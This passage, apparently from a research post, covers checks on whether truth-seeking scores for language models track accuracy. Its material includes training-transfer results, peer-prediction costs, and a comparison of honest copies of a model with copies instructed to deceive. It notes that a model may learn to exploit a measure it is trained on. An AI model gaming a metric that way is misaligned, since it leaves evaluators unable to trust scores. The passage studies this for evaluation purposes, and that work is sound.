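Only two pairs showed significant transfer. On conceptual questions, training for consistency made models better at resolving conceptual confusion. In forecasting, training for accuracy made models more consistent.

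However, forecasting accuracy did not improve with training on any other measure. Accuracy may therefore produce consistency, but not the other way around. If so, consistency could still help rank models not trained for it, but it would be a poor training target.

When the researchers trained a model directly on the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy, its forecasts improved on similar questions. The model became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A lack of room for improvement therefore cannot be the only reason the other measures failed.

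In one other method that transferred well, the researchers rewarded a model for mentioning a large share of the considerations that people had raised, without penalizing it for adding more or reaching a different conclusion. The model improved greatly on other domains and measures. But the training seems to have made it better at thinking of considerations, not at weighing them. Adding Brier-score training afterwards worked poorly, even though the two methods seem complementary.

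The post concludes that truth-seeking is a cluster of separate qualities. The lack of correlation between forecasting and paper-review accuracy across system prompts supports this. But transfer can also be poor because a model learns to exploit one measure, or because a measure is too noisy to show an improvement. Coaching a student for one exam may not help with another, even if good students tend to do well on both.

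More capable models could score higher on many measures even if training a model on one measure doesn't change its scores on the others. A researcher who validates mutual predictability should therefore call it a measure of consistency, and test separately whether it predicts forecasting accuracy, resistance to sycophancy or anything else.

### What each check adds, and its cost

| Check | What it can show that agreement with Arena cannot | What it needs | Scale of a published example |
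|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | Whether the score follows accuracy in a particular domain | An answer key | $1,500 in model fees for the whole Martingale Score study |
| Known dishonesty | Whether the score separates honest answers from lies when ability is equal | A model that will follow both instructions | Groups of about five problems, with a judge of 0.6 billion parameters |
| Optimization | Whether raising the score also raises accuracy | An answer key, and a model that researchers can train or sample many times | 300,000 new answers for the main version of the GSM8K experiment |

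These checks usually take more work than a comparison with Arena. Peer prediction takes more computing time to test than scores that treat each model separately. Qiu and colleagues estimate that scoring two small models on about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary judge to assess one model. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if the time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, scoring them would take 900 to 3,600 hours. Using 1,000 questions would reduce this to about 24 to 97 hours.

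Optimizing a model for the score is the most demanding check. Outsiders cannot freely retrain models whose weights are private, so they may have to test small open models and hope the results apply to the private ones.

Comparing honest and deceptive copies of a model is probably the best choice for a researcher who can add only one check. It controls for ability and works with closed models that accept the instructions. It also works on the open-ended questions the score is meant for, because the researcher knows which copy was told to deceive. On a philosophical question, though, nobody can confirm that that copy actually wrote something false.
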